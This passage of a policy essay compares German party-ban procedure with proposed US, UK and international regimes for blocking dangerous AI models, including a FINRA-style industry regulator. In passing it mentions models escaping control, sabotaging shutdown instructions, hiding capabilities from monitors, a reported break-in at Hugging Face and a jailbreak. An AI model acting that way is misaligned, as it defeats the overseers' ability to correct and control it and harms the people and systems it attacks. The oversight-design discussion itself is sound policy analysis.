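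The law sets no end date for a party ban and no procedure for readmission. By contrast, when a person forfeits basic rights because they fought the democratic order, the Court can shorten or lift a long forfeiture after two years.

### The dispute over the AfD

The Alternative for Germany (AfD), a far-right party, came second in the 2025 federal election and is the largest opposition group in the Bundestag. By August 2026 it had passed 40 percent in polls in some states, according to Henrich's *Warum so viele Juristen ein AfD-Verbotsverfahren fordern*. The party's size makes it much harder to dismiss as powerless than the NPD. The main legal question is whether the party as a whole is working against the democratic order.

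The courts have so far considered only how the domestic intelligence service, which answers to the interior minister, may classify the AfD. The service first classified the party as a suspected case of right-wing extremism, which allows surveillance. Courts up to the Federal Administrative Court upheld that classification, and the AfD complained to the Constitutional Court in August 2025, according to European Pravda's *"АдН" оскаржила "екстремістську" класифікацію у Конституційному суді* (2025).

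In May 2025 the service raised the AfD's classification to confirmed right-wing extremist. The administrative court in Cologne provisionally blocked the higher classification in February 2026. The court was sufficiently certain that some people in the AfD were working against the democratic order, but did not find that they shaped the party's overall character. The AfD remains a suspected case for now. The full hearing starts on 10 March 2027, and the loser can appeal, according to dpa-AFX's *Verwaltungsgericht Köln* (2026).

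The three applicants do not have to wait for that judgment. In June 2026 the Society for Civil Rights, a campaign group, published a donor-funded legal report that rated the chances of a ban as good. It found no faction left in the AfD that publicly and consistently opposed the party's radicals, according to News.at's *Gutachten*. More than 1,000 lawyers then called for an application. Hans-Jürgen Papier, a former president of the Constitutional Court, advised against one because he thought it would currently be hard to prove that the legal requirements were met.

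No body had applied for a ban on the AfD by 6 December 2026. An earlier motion by 113 members of the Bundestag lapsed without a vote after the governing coalition collapsed. The parties now in government disagree. The Social Democrats' parliamentary leaders want a joint federal and state working group to prepare a case, while the conservative chancellor, Friedrich Merz, considers the legal hurdles very high, according to Deutschlandfunk's *AfD-Verbot* (2026). Deutschlandfunk's *Bundesjustizministerin Hubig (SPD) dringt auf Klarheit über AfD-Verbotsverfahren* (2026) reports that the conservative group leader, Thorsten Frei, fears a failed application would give the AfD a seal of approval. The AfD's co-leader, Alice Weidel, expects an application in 2027 and says supporters of an application are gathering votes in the Bundesrat.

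The Court can also ban part of a party. In August 2026, defence minister Boris Pistorius and Cem Özdemir, the premier of Baden-Württemberg, proposed concentrating on the AfD's branches in Thuringia, Saxony, Saxony-Anhalt and Brandenburg. The evidence might be stronger there, since domestic intelligence had classified all four as confirmed extremist. Analysts told the Financial Times that such a case could take at least two years, according to Kommersant's *Конституционный суд Германии попросили запретить часть партии «АдГ»* (2026).

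In Saxony-Anhalt, the AfD's candidate for premier was due to face a vote in the state parliament on 8 December and was three votes short of an absolute majority. If he won, his government would control the state's votes in the Bundesrat, one of the three bodies that can apply for a party ban. His government would also have to carry out any ban on the AfD within the state, unless the Court arranged enforcement differently.

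### The costs, and the limits of the comparison

The second NPD case took just over three years from application to judgment, after a year of preparation. The first took about two years and ended without a decision on the party. While a case is pending, the accused party can keep campaigning and, if it wins enough votes, collecting public money. These delays are a serious drawback if the party is a real danger, though they also give it time to answer the evidence.

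Politicians' control over applications for a ban is harder to defend. The NPD argued that larger parties could seek to ban it through the Bundestag or Bundesrat, while it had no way to bring a case against them. The Court rejected this objection. Politicians can also decline to bring a strong case because they fear losing it or need the party's votes. By November 2026 more than a million people had signed a petition to examine a ban on the AfD, but they could not require anyone to apply. An independent investigating office, like the agency suggested for the EU, would at least make politicians explain a refusal.

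An AI developer has rights to property, free speech and a fair procedure, but it does not have a role in elections comparable to a party's. Banning a party takes a choice away from voters and can unseat elected members. Withdrawing an AI model may hurt its customers, but it does not change who can govern them. A government therefore needs less justification to restrict a model than to ban a party, and it can order a temporary withdrawal without waiting for a court.

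The Court's test of whether a party could succeed would also work poorly for AI companies. A party with few supporters cannot easily overthrow a democracy, but a small developer could release a dangerous model. A regulator would therefore need to examine what the model can do, whatever the company's size.

The rules on informants are more useful. Government evaluators working inside AI companies, as under the SAFE AI Act, might influence the decisions that officials later condemn. They could also learn how a company planned to defend itself. Evaluators should therefore record any advice they give and stay out of the company's legal discussions. Any case against the company should rest on tests that others can repeat.

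## Proposed government regulators with power to block AI models

Most of the American bills on frontier AI would let a cabinet secretary, whom the President can dismiss at any time, decide whether to block a model. In Germany, by comparison, judges whom no government can dismiss decide whether to ban a political party. The American bills' sponsors could not simply have created a more independent regulator, because the Supreme Court no longer allows the usual way of doing so.

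### What the Supreme Court left to Congress

For about 90 years, Congress protected the heads of some agencies by letting the President dismiss them only for causes listed in statute. The Supreme Court approved this protection for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition and consumer fraud, in *Humphrey's Executor* (1935). In March 2025, President Trump dismissed FTC commissioner Rebecca Slaughter without alleging any of those causes. On 29 June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court ended the protection for heads of agencies that exercise executive power.

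The same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court kept Lisa Cook in office as a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Trump had tried to remove her over allegations of mortgage fraud, which she denied. In a May 2025 order, the Court had called the Federal Reserve a "uniquely structured, quasi-private entity" with roots in the country's first national banks.

An AI regulator that investigated companies, ordered models off the market and collected fines would resemble the FTC much more than a central bank. Congress could still put a bipartisan commission in charge of it, but the President could dismiss any commissioner who refused to open a case against one of his critics or insisted on opening one against a friend.

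Congress can still control how the regulator reaches a decision. A statute can require written reasons, set deadlines and name the official who must investigate. In the Pentagon case, Judge Lin ruled against the department partly because the wrong official had assessed the risk and the Secretary had not discussed milder measures. Such rules do little unless a court can enforce them, and the statute the Commerce Department relied on for its June order against Anthropic exempts export controls from the usual court review.

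*Slaughter* concerned the heads of agencies, and most federal employees below them have separate job protection. Congress could therefore require career engineers to sign a technical finding before a secretary blocks a model. Their job protection is also incomplete, because a January 2025 executive order revived a plan to move career staff who influence policy into less secure posts. Congress can also demand regular reports on the cases a regulator opened or declined. These reports would matter most when the opposition controls a committee that can call officials to explain those decisions.

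The President cannot dismiss state officials, so a federal law that left state AI rules in place would keep some enforcers outside his control.

### The July version of the FRONTIER Act

The most detailed blocking procedure is in the *FRONTIER Act*, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House on 23 July 2026. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This is a risk that the model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model would have to contribute by providing help with a weapon when such help is not publicly available, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control.

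The Secretary could start with a provisional order. He would have to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless he explained in writing that the danger left no time. The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have to rule within 30 days of the request. The provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would need a written finding with facts and reasons, and would last 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it on a new finding.

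Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it and describe the repair, if one was possible. The Secretary would have to lift the order once the developer met the conditions, and to answer any application within 14 days. Congress would receive a copy of every order within three days. This would be a large improvement on Lutnick's letter of 12 June, which contained no reasons or conditions.

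The Secretary would still hold most of the power. He would have to consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security, but he would appoint that official and could disregard the advice. He could also choose the officer who hears the developer's objections. A technical assessment would be required only before a final order, and only if he had already published a method for it, so he could avoid the assessment by not publishing a method.

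The bill's limits on court review are more troubling. A developer could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, which would have to set a schedule within ten days. But no court could review a provisional order until a final one followed. A Secretary could let a provisional order run for 45 days, much longer than the 18-day shutdown of Fable in June, and avoid court review by never issuing a final order. The bill makes an exception for claims that the law, or the Secretary's authority under it, violates the Constitution. That wording does not clearly cover a claim that a particular order was retaliation, the kind of claim that won Anthropic an injunction in California within 17 days.

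The bill would make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to limit a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any attempt to bypass it. But the rule would cover only limits imposed for that reason, so an official who cited foreign access to a model, or gave no reason, could argue that it did not apply.

Government-licensed private assessors would do most of the checking. They would report at least every six months and refer any imminent danger to the Secretary within 72 hours. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an assessor, but the Secretary's emergency powers would cover any company that trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A smaller developer's model could therefore be dangerous enough to block without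 any outside assessor checking it.

State attorneys general could choose to receive safety reports and sue developers that broke the reporting and assessment rules, for up to $1 million per violation per day. This would offer some protection if the federal government spared its friends, though a lawsuit by the US Attorney General would pause the state's case. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office also shows that the bill was meant to override closely related safety laws in California, New York and Illinois.

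### Three competing versions of a Commerce regulator

Trahan has since revised the bill, and the 45-day and 90-day limits belong to the July version. On 19 November she released an outline that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Hashim and colleagues describe the revised FRONTIER Act as the least prescriptive of the three main bills. It sets no binding federal safety standards, they write, but it would still let the government block dangerous models. Obernolte has not formally joined the bill.

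Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. In October, he had argued that voluntary promises would fail because of "too much profit motive" and because companies that put safety first could fall behind, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. His bill would require approval before an advanced model is released and would rely on private assessors to test it.

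Under the draft SAFE AI Act, government evaluators at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, would test models themselves, including before a company used a model internally. CAISI could also limit the growth of capabilities and require human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, wrote the draft with Celeste Maloy, a Republican.

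Government testers and private assessors are vulnerable to different kinds of pressure. CAISI's staff work in the department whose Secretary would decide whether to block a model, and he could make clear to them which result he wanted. Private assessors depend on developers for business and on the government for their licences. ARI, an advocacy group, argues that the government must do the testing at first because no independent private market for it exists yet. It proposes that private assessors take over gradually, with government approval.

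That seems the better order, provided the testers can publish results the Secretary dislikes. The need for testers with close access is also growing. Nat Purser, of a research institute that supports mandatory audits, says in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) that more powerful models are harder to oversee and understand.

### Bills that use other departments

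The AI Kill Switch Act would give the Department of Homeland Security the power to block AI models. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The department would consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence before ordering emergency action, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026).

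Developers would have to keep the ability to stop a model from answering, cut off its users and shut it down completely, according to Tom's Hardware. They would also have to report certain incidents within 15 days, including unintended conduct that kills ten or more people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage, sabotage of a shutdown instruction, and hiding a capability from monitors. Fifteen days is a long time for a model that can copy itself or attack networks, and the July FRONTIER Act would generally allow 72 hours.

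The bill's definitions would also exclude some dangerous cases. The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. A newly released model might not qualify because it had no revenue the year before, unless officials counted it as a new version of an older system. Broadband Breakfast points out that incidents during structured testing would not count either. The Hugging Face break-in, which prompted the bill, might have fallen outside it because it began during a test of an unreleased model. Writing better definitions will take time. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that four years after Congress passed a cyber-incident law, officials still had no settled definition of a reportable "critical" incident.

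The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would set up a testing programme at the Department of Energy, which already runs the national nuclear laboratories. The programme would cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would be barred from releasing such a model without taking part, and violators would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill does not set a score that a model must reach, so the testers could find a serious danger and still lack clear authority to block the model's release.

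The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would instead halt advanced AI development across the industry until a new federal department had safeguards in place. Because the halt would apply to every company, an official would find it harder to use it to punish one. The department could still show favouritism when deciding which projects fell under the ban and when development could resume. After *Slaughter*, the President could dismiss the official who made those decisions.

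Representative Pramila Jayapal's charter framework would have the same weakness for smaller companies, which would get their charters from a new federal authority. Broadband Breakfast reports that charter fees would fund this authority and that a bipartisan council of state attorneys general would advise it. The largest companies would need approval from Congress. That would protect them from the President but make them depend on politicians who might want their donations or resent their support for an opponent.

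The main proposals compare as follows, with Anthropic's own draft included because it gives the final decision to a judge.

| Proposal | Who tests | Who can stop a model | On what ground | Timing, appeal and penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Licensed private assessors | The Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Provisional order for up to 45 days; hearing, then court review of a final order; up to $10 million per violation per day, and prison for wilful breaches |
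| MONITOR Act | Private assessors | A new regulator in Commerce | The developer lacks approval | Approval comes before release |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators | The Commerce Secretary | The release seems unacceptably dangerous | Emergency powers almost at once, most others after 18 months; liability to third parties |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Relies on developers' incident reports | Homeland Security | Possible catastrophic harm | Reports within 15 days; up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order |
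| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | The Department of Energy | The statute bars the release | The developer has not taken part in testing | Testing before release; at least $1 million a day |
| Anthropic's draft | Registered outside evaluators | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Foreseeable, imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage | Evaluators report danger within 72 hours; a judge rules before any halt |

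If a statute has no special appeal procedure, a company can normally use the Administrative Procedure Act to ask a federal court to overturn an arbitrary order. The order usually stays in force unless the court suspends it.

None of these proposals is law. Democrats will control both houses from January, but AP notes that Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry. In September, the July FRONTIER Act was still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Obernolte hoped for a November hearing (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

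### Licensing and free speech

A law that requires approval before release may also have to satisfy the First Amendment. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which stop people from publishing instead of punishing them afterwards. Courts have not settled whether releasing an AI model counts as speech. Developers can argue that they shape what their models say and that published weights communicate research. The government can reply that it is regulating what a model can do, such as hack a bank, rather than the opinions the model expresses.

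The clearest rules come from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a system that required cinemas to get a licence from state censors before showing a film. The Court held that the censor must prove that the law does not protect the film, and must either issue the licence or go to court within a short, fixed period. The court must then rule promptly. In other cases the Supreme Court required clear standards, because an official with unlimited discretion can refuse a licence to someone whose opinions he dislikes.

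The Court requires fewer procedural safeguards when a licence does not depend on content. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), it upheld a permit system for large events in parks that lacked some of the *Freedman* procedures. The city still needed standards specific enough for a court to check its decisions. A licence based only on a model's hacking ability might qualify for this more lenient treatment, but one that also depended on the model's political answers probably would not.

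A 1990s dispute over encryption is a closer parallel to AI. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required him to get a government licence before publishing encryption software online. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled for him, partly because the rules gave officials too much discretion and didn't give applicants an adequate way to go to court. The full court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed the rules, so the case left no binding precedent. But the panel's objections would apply just as well to the June letter, which came from the department that administered the export rules.

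*Governing AI R&D* (2025) argues that an approval system may also raise questions of procedural due process, the right to a fair procedure before the government takes something away. It says equal protection, the rule against unjustified unequal treatment, is unlikely to matter in lawsuits over model releases. A developer that officials had singled out would therefore probably need to argue that they violated its free speech rights or the statute.

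Congress would be wise to include the *Freedman* safeguards even if the courts might not demand them. The most useful would be a deadline for every application. Under a framework that the Institute for Security and Technology's experts reviewed in June, a developer could release its model if CAISI missed the deadline. This prevents officials from blocking a company through delay, but it also lets a model through when the testers are short of staff. A better rule would make the regulator go to court at the deadline and publicly justify more time. The model would stay off the market for the few days a judge needed to decide.

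The burden of proof should also rest on the government, as it does at the hearing under the July FRONTIER Act, where the Secretary must show "adequate evidence" for the order. That test is weak, but a stricter one could be dangerous in the first few days, before anyone has had time to repeat the experiments. The standard could rise with time, so that a short order would require only credible evidence, while a 90-day order would require proof that the model probably exceeded a published limit.

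### Anthropic's proposals

On 30 November Dario Amodei renewed his June call for the government to have the power to block dangerous models through a defined administrative process. This went well beyond what he had sought little more than a year earlier. In 2025 he was urging Congress to make developers disclose their testing methods and publish plans for reducing risks before release, according to Biometric Update.

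Anthropic had already circulated a draft bill in October. It would let the government stop a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to order the model stopped, and no other agency could suspend a model.

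After *Slaughter*, this judicial check is the strongest protection against political capture in any American proposal, because the President cannot dismiss a federal judge. It need not be very slow, since judges can issue temporary orders within hours in an emergency. If the draft had been law in June, Lutnick would have had to show a judge his evidence about the jailbreak before Fable went offline. The draft does much less to prevent inaction. If the Commerce Secretary wanted to protect a friendly company, nobody else in the federal government could ask the judge to stop its model.

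The administrative process Amodei described on 30 November might let an agency act first and a court review the decision afterwards. That would be faster, but it would be safer only if the developer could get to court within days. The July FRONTIER Act sets out a detailed process in which judicial review comes last.

One objection is that a large developer is asking for rules that its smaller rivals would struggle to afford to follow. A new company may run out of money paying for tests, lawyers and months of delay that an established company can afford. The established company could also keep selling its older models while a challenger waited for approval, and it could gain further if it helped write the tests.

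Anthropic's proposed thresholds partly address this objection. Its June framework would cover only developers that build very large models and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Most start-ups would be exempt. A fast-growing rival would still face new costs when it crossed the threshold, and the rules might not cover an inexpensive but dangerous model. A regulator could address both problems by charging fees in proportion to revenue and applying the emergency powers to any model that failed a published test.

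The draft's critics are more concerned that it asks too little of Anthropic. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) objects that the draft would override important state laws while offering weaker enforcement than the FRONTIER Act. He suspects that Anthropic fears enforcement against itself more than it fears a government unable to restrain the industry.

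Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, also finds the draft weaker than the July bill on rule-making and emergency shutdowns. But he accepts that someone who takes safety seriously might limit those powers, because they are the ones a president could most easily abuse against a company he disliked. Anthropic has good reason to fear this, because it was the target of both US orders in 2026. Its proposal to involve a judge would protect its competitors just as well. The override of state laws is harder to justify on the same grounds, since it would remove enforcers the president does not control.

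### A British regulator and an international body

ControlAI, a campaign group based in London, wants Britain to create its own AI regulator. Its plan *A Narrow Path* (2024) proposes that national regulators license large training runs and the data centres used for them. Parliament would face no equivalent of *Slaughter* and could give the regulator's leaders fixed terms and protection from dismissal, but it could also repeal that protection by an ordinary vote. Ministers can apply pressure in other ways. In January 2025 the government pushed out the chair of the competition authority and temporarily replaced him with a former head of Amazon's UK business.

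The regulator could most easily enforce its orders against companies with laboratories or data centres in Britain, such as Google DeepMind. If Tarnwick, the invented developer, trained its model in Texas and had no British office, the regulator could not stop the training. It could prevent most British customers from using the model, but only with help from internet providers, app stores and payment companies.

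Under Britain's Online Safety Act 2023, the communications regulator Ofcom can already ask a court to make companies withdraw their services from a website that breaks the rules. An AI regulator with the same power would avoid the problem that Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, had with DeepSeek, and a judge would see the evidence before the block began. Some people would still get round the block, and businesses might move their AI work abroad.

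A ban on dangerous training would need several governments to cooperate. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian research group, proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would limit the size of training runs and prohibit research that led towards superintelligence. To check that others complied, they would track AI chips and verify how data centres used them.

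The coalition could detect a forbidden training run, but the host country's government would have to stop it. That government might own shares in the developer, use its models in the armed forces or hope to overtake the other members. If it refused to act, the others could cut off its chip supply or impose sanctions, though this would be hard to do against the United States or China. WADA faced a smaller version of this problem at the Moscow laboratory, where someone altered the data before WADA's experts had finished copying it. An AI agreement would therefore need inspectors with a standing right of entry, and an automatic penalty for any government that refused them access, even without proof of what it was hiding.

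## Proposals for an industry body modelled on FINRA

Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress can no longer stop a president from dismissing the heads of a federal AI regulator. Several proposals from 2026 would give much of the regulator's work to a private body whose directors the president does not appoint. Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit organisation that writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation (SRO), so its rules bind its industry, but a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it and can overturn its decisions.

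### How FINRA excludes a broker

Nearly every firm that trades securities for the public has to belong to FINRA. Its examiners inspect firms' records and follow up customers' complaints, and they can demand documents and testimony. Refusing to cooperate is itself an offence, and FINRA often bars people from the industry for it.

Most cases end in a settlement. In November 2026 a fast-growing brokerage agreed to pay $4.2 million, partly because it had approved more than 120,000 accounts without properly checking who the customers were. More than 50 people had submitted a landscape photograph instead of an identity document, according to A&O Shearman's *FINRA Fines Brokerage Firm $4.2 Million* (2026). The firm neither admitted nor denied the findings, and it stayed in business.

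If a case doesn't settle, FINRA's enforcement lawyers need permission from a separate office within FINRA to file a complaint. The case then goes to a panel, usually made up of a professional hearing officer employed by FINRA and two people from the industry. The broker can appeal to the National Adjudicatory Council, a FINRA committee with a majority of members from outside the industry, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal appeals court.

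The internal appeal suspends the penalty. Under FINRA's rules, a further appeal to the SEC has generally suspended a fine but not a bar or an expulsion, so a firm could close before any public official reviewed its case.

In a typical year, FINRA bars a few hundred people and expels only a handful of firms. A bar has no end date, and a barred broker can return only if a firm applies to employ them and FINRA agrees, subject to review by the SEC.

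### Who runs FINRA and who pays

Member firms' fees pay for most of FINRA's work. FINRA also keeps the fines it imposes, though its policy is to spend them on special projects and not rely on them for running costs.

FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry (Thomas, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, 2026). Firms vote only for candidates from their own size class (FINRA, *Election Notice*, 2026), so large brokerages cannot outvote small ones for the small firms' seats. The chair, Scott Curtis, is chief operating officer of the brokerage Raymond James (Randall, *FINRA reelects Curtis as chair, adds small-firm voice in Gettenberg*, 2026).

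The public majority dates from a scandal. In 1996 the SEC found that FINRA's predecessor, which then owned the Nasdaq stock market, had not properly investigated breaches of some of its rules or enforced them. It also found that Nasdaq's dealers had too much influence over the organisation. The SEC ordered 14 changes, including more seats for outsiders.

In November 2026 FINRA asked the SEC to let industry governors outnumber public ones by one or two. Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules Imposed After 1996 SEC Enforcement* (2026) reports that the audit committee would keep its public majority. FINRA argues that the old conflict of interest ended when its predecessor gave up Nasdaq in 2006. That is true of Nasdaq, but governors from brokerages would still oversee the regulation of their own firms. The request also shows how easily an AI body could lose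 a public majority that rested only on its own bylaws and an agency's order, since the industry could wait for a friendlier agency and ask to have it removed.

### The legal limits on private exclusion

In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the D.C. Circuit restricted FINRA's power to expel firms. A FINRA panel had ordered Alpine, a Utah brokerage, expelled and told it to stop certain practices while it appealed. FINRA's lawyers then accused Alpine of ignoring that instruction and sought to expel it immediately through a fast-track proceeding.

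The court let the proceeding continue but barred FINRA from carrying out an expulsion until the SEC had reviewed the merits or the time for requesting a review had passed. A later SEC ruling would have been little use to Alpine, because an expelled brokerage can't do business while it waits. The court's ruling was preliminary, so it decided only that Alpine would probably win on this point.

The court relied on the private non-delegation doctrine, which limits how much government power Congress can give to private parties. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of coal producers and miners set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. Four years later it upheld a revised law under which private boards proposed coal prices and a federal commission made the final decision. A private body may therefore do much of the work as long as a public agency has actual control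 over the result.

It is less clear how much control the agency needs over individual cases. In 2024 two federal appeals courts disagreed about whether a private horse racing authority could investigate and punish people if the FTC reviewed its decisions only afterwards. In October 2026 a broker asked the Supreme Court to hear a challenge to FINRA's power to impose fines in-house (Corso, 2026, *Justices Urged To Hear Case Targeting FINRA Enforcement*).

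A second limit comes from competition law. North Carolina's dental board had eight members, six of them practising dentists elected by other dentists. Dentists complained to the board that people without a dental licence were whitening teeth, and most complaints were about low prices rather than injuries. The board sent at least 47 letters telling whiteners and their suppliers to stop, and many left the market.

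In *North Carolina Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the state's dental board argued that it was exempt from federal competition law because it was a state agency. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that when people who compete in a market control the body that regulates it, the exemption applies only if the state actively supervises them. The supervisor must not compete in the market itself and must have the power to veto or change decisions. It must also review the substance of those decisions in practice, because merely being able to step in isn't enough.

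Congress could exempt an AI body from competition law, so these conditions would not necessarily apply to it. They are still a sensible minimum, because AI developers deciding whether a rival may release a cheaper model would have the same conflict of interest as the dentists.

### The proposals of 2026

On 25 June 2026, while Anthropic's Fable 5 was still offline, Google published *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America*, which proposes a "frontier AI regulatory organization" (FARO) with a board of independent directors and industry representatives. The Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department could supervise it. A company would become a member by developing a frontier model, defined at first as one trained with 10^26 computing operations and later by what the model can do.

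Under Google's plan, auditors hired by the developers would check once a year whether each company had followed its own published safety framework. *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026) describes these audits as voluntary. The company could respond to the findings and plan repairs before the auditors finished their report. The report would go to the FARO in confidence, so the public would not learn if a company had failed to follow its framework. Substantive tests of the models would come later.

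Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, went further on 14 July. His *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposes a standards body whose board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Companies would first share models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, frontier models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The body would eventually write its own secret tests, so that developers could not train their models to pass, and it could also coordinate an industry-wide slowdown. Hassabis wanted it running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

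The third proposal came from inside the administration. In July, Eastland and Cook of Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator, similar to FINRA, that would report to the SEC. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing the plan, which President Trump had not yet seen. It would give Wall Street and Silicon Valley a larger role in setting safety standards. It was unclear who would pay for the regulator, what it would test or how the SEC would supervise it.

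Bessent's plan seems to have stalled. In September he told a House committee that the administration had spent six months on a framework for AI (Yeni Safak, *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*). At the same hearing he warned against letting the large labs capture their regulator and opposed exempting them from liability (FedScoop, *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). About a week later the White House chose the voluntary accord instead, and Trump then put Jay Clayton in charge of AI policy.

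By early December the administration had neither announced a FINRA-style body nor publicly dropped the idea. Clayton's task force could still revive the idea in its recommendations. Clayton chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020, so he knows how the agency supervises FINRA.

### How Mark Thomas would build it

Thomas, a Harvard Law School graduate who has worked at the White House budget office, first proposed a FINRA for AI in April. He argued in Lawfare that the Frontier Model Forum, a voluntary association of leading developers, already had some of the necessary parts but lacked legal authority, compulsory membership and government oversight. His July article contains the most detailed of the four designs, and the only one that covers enforcement in much detail.

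Every company with a model trained on at least 10^26 operations would have to join. The supervising agency would set this threshold, since existing members might otherwise change it to keep competitors from voting or to burden them with costs. Thomas would build the agency around CAISI, which would stay in the Commerce Department but leave the standards institute it now belongs to. The work would be divided as follows.

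| Function | The private body | The supervising agency |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Drafts them | Approves or edits them, and writes its own if the body misses a deadline |
| Investigation | Audits developers and tests models | Can enforce the rules directly |
| Penalties | Extra tests and closer monitoring | Suspension of a released model and large fines |
| Appeals | The board hears the first | Hears the second, before a federal court |
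| Budget | Proposes it | Approves it |
| Board | Chooses and removes its own members | Can veto a new member |

The board would have two or three more independent governors than industry ones. Governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years. Developers as a group would elect the industry governors instead of each appointing one, so that no company had a seat of its own.

A new independent governor would need majority support from both the independent and the industry governors. Suppose the board has seven independent and five industry seats, and one independent governor retires. A nominating committee with an independent majority proposes a candidate, who needs votes from four of the six remaining independents and three of the five industry governors. The independents could therefore block an industry ally, and the industry could block someone it considered hostile or ignorant.

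This also gives three industry governors a veto. If they reject every candidate until two more independents have retired, the board loses its independent majority. Thomas doesn't say what would happen in a deadlock. The simplest remedy would be to let retiring governors stay until they are replaced, so that the industry would gain nothing from delay. The first independent governors would have to be chosen another way, and Thomas suggests naming them in the statute or using a selection committee that includes civil society.

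A compulsory levy on companies that sell computing power would fund the industry body, and those companies would pass the cost on to their customers. The statute would set minimum and maximum rates for the levy. Thomas expects top engineers to cost about $1 million a year each, far more than the government pays.

A compulsory levy would avoid much of WADA's funding problem, because no payer could legally withhold its share in protest at a ruling. Thomas also says it would dilute each developer's influence over the budget, but this is less convincing because Google, Amazon and Microsoft would pay much of the levy. The minimum rate would protect the body better than dividing the cost among payers would.

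Letting only the agency order suspensions is consistent with the law after *Alpine*. A private body that took a model off the market before any official had reviewed the case would invite the same kind of lawsuit. This arrangement also suits emergencies, because the agency could act at once without first reviewing a private body's order.

But Thomas reserves to the agency only the power to suspend models already on sale. New models would have to pass the private body's safety tests before deployment, so the body could keep a model off the market by failing it. The delay would be costly for a company with an older model to sell, and a start-up with a single product might not survive it. The start-up would surely cite *Alpine* in a legal challenge. Requiring the agency to confirm or overturn each failed test within a short deadline would make the arrangement easier to defend in court and fairer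 to the start-up. Thomas also does not say how a suspension would end. The agency could adopt the July FRONTIER Act's requirement that each order state the conditions for lifting it.

### Whether a private board restores independence

Thomas accepts that the president will control any supervising agency. He argues that independence would come from the private board, whose members the president cannot dismiss.

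This arrangement would give Tarnwick, the invented developer, limited protection if the president disliked its chief executive. Even if the private body tested Tarnwick's model and passed it, the head of the supervising agency, who owes his job to the president, could still enforce the rules himself and suspend the model. The private body's board would have no vote on the suspension. The favourable test result would help Tarnwick in court, since the agency would have to explain why it disagreed with the experts, but the model would probably be off the market by then.

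If the president liked Tarnwick, the board would be more useful. It could fail an unreleased model, and everyone would know that the specialists had found the model dangerous. But Tarnwick would appeal to the agency, which could reverse the decision.

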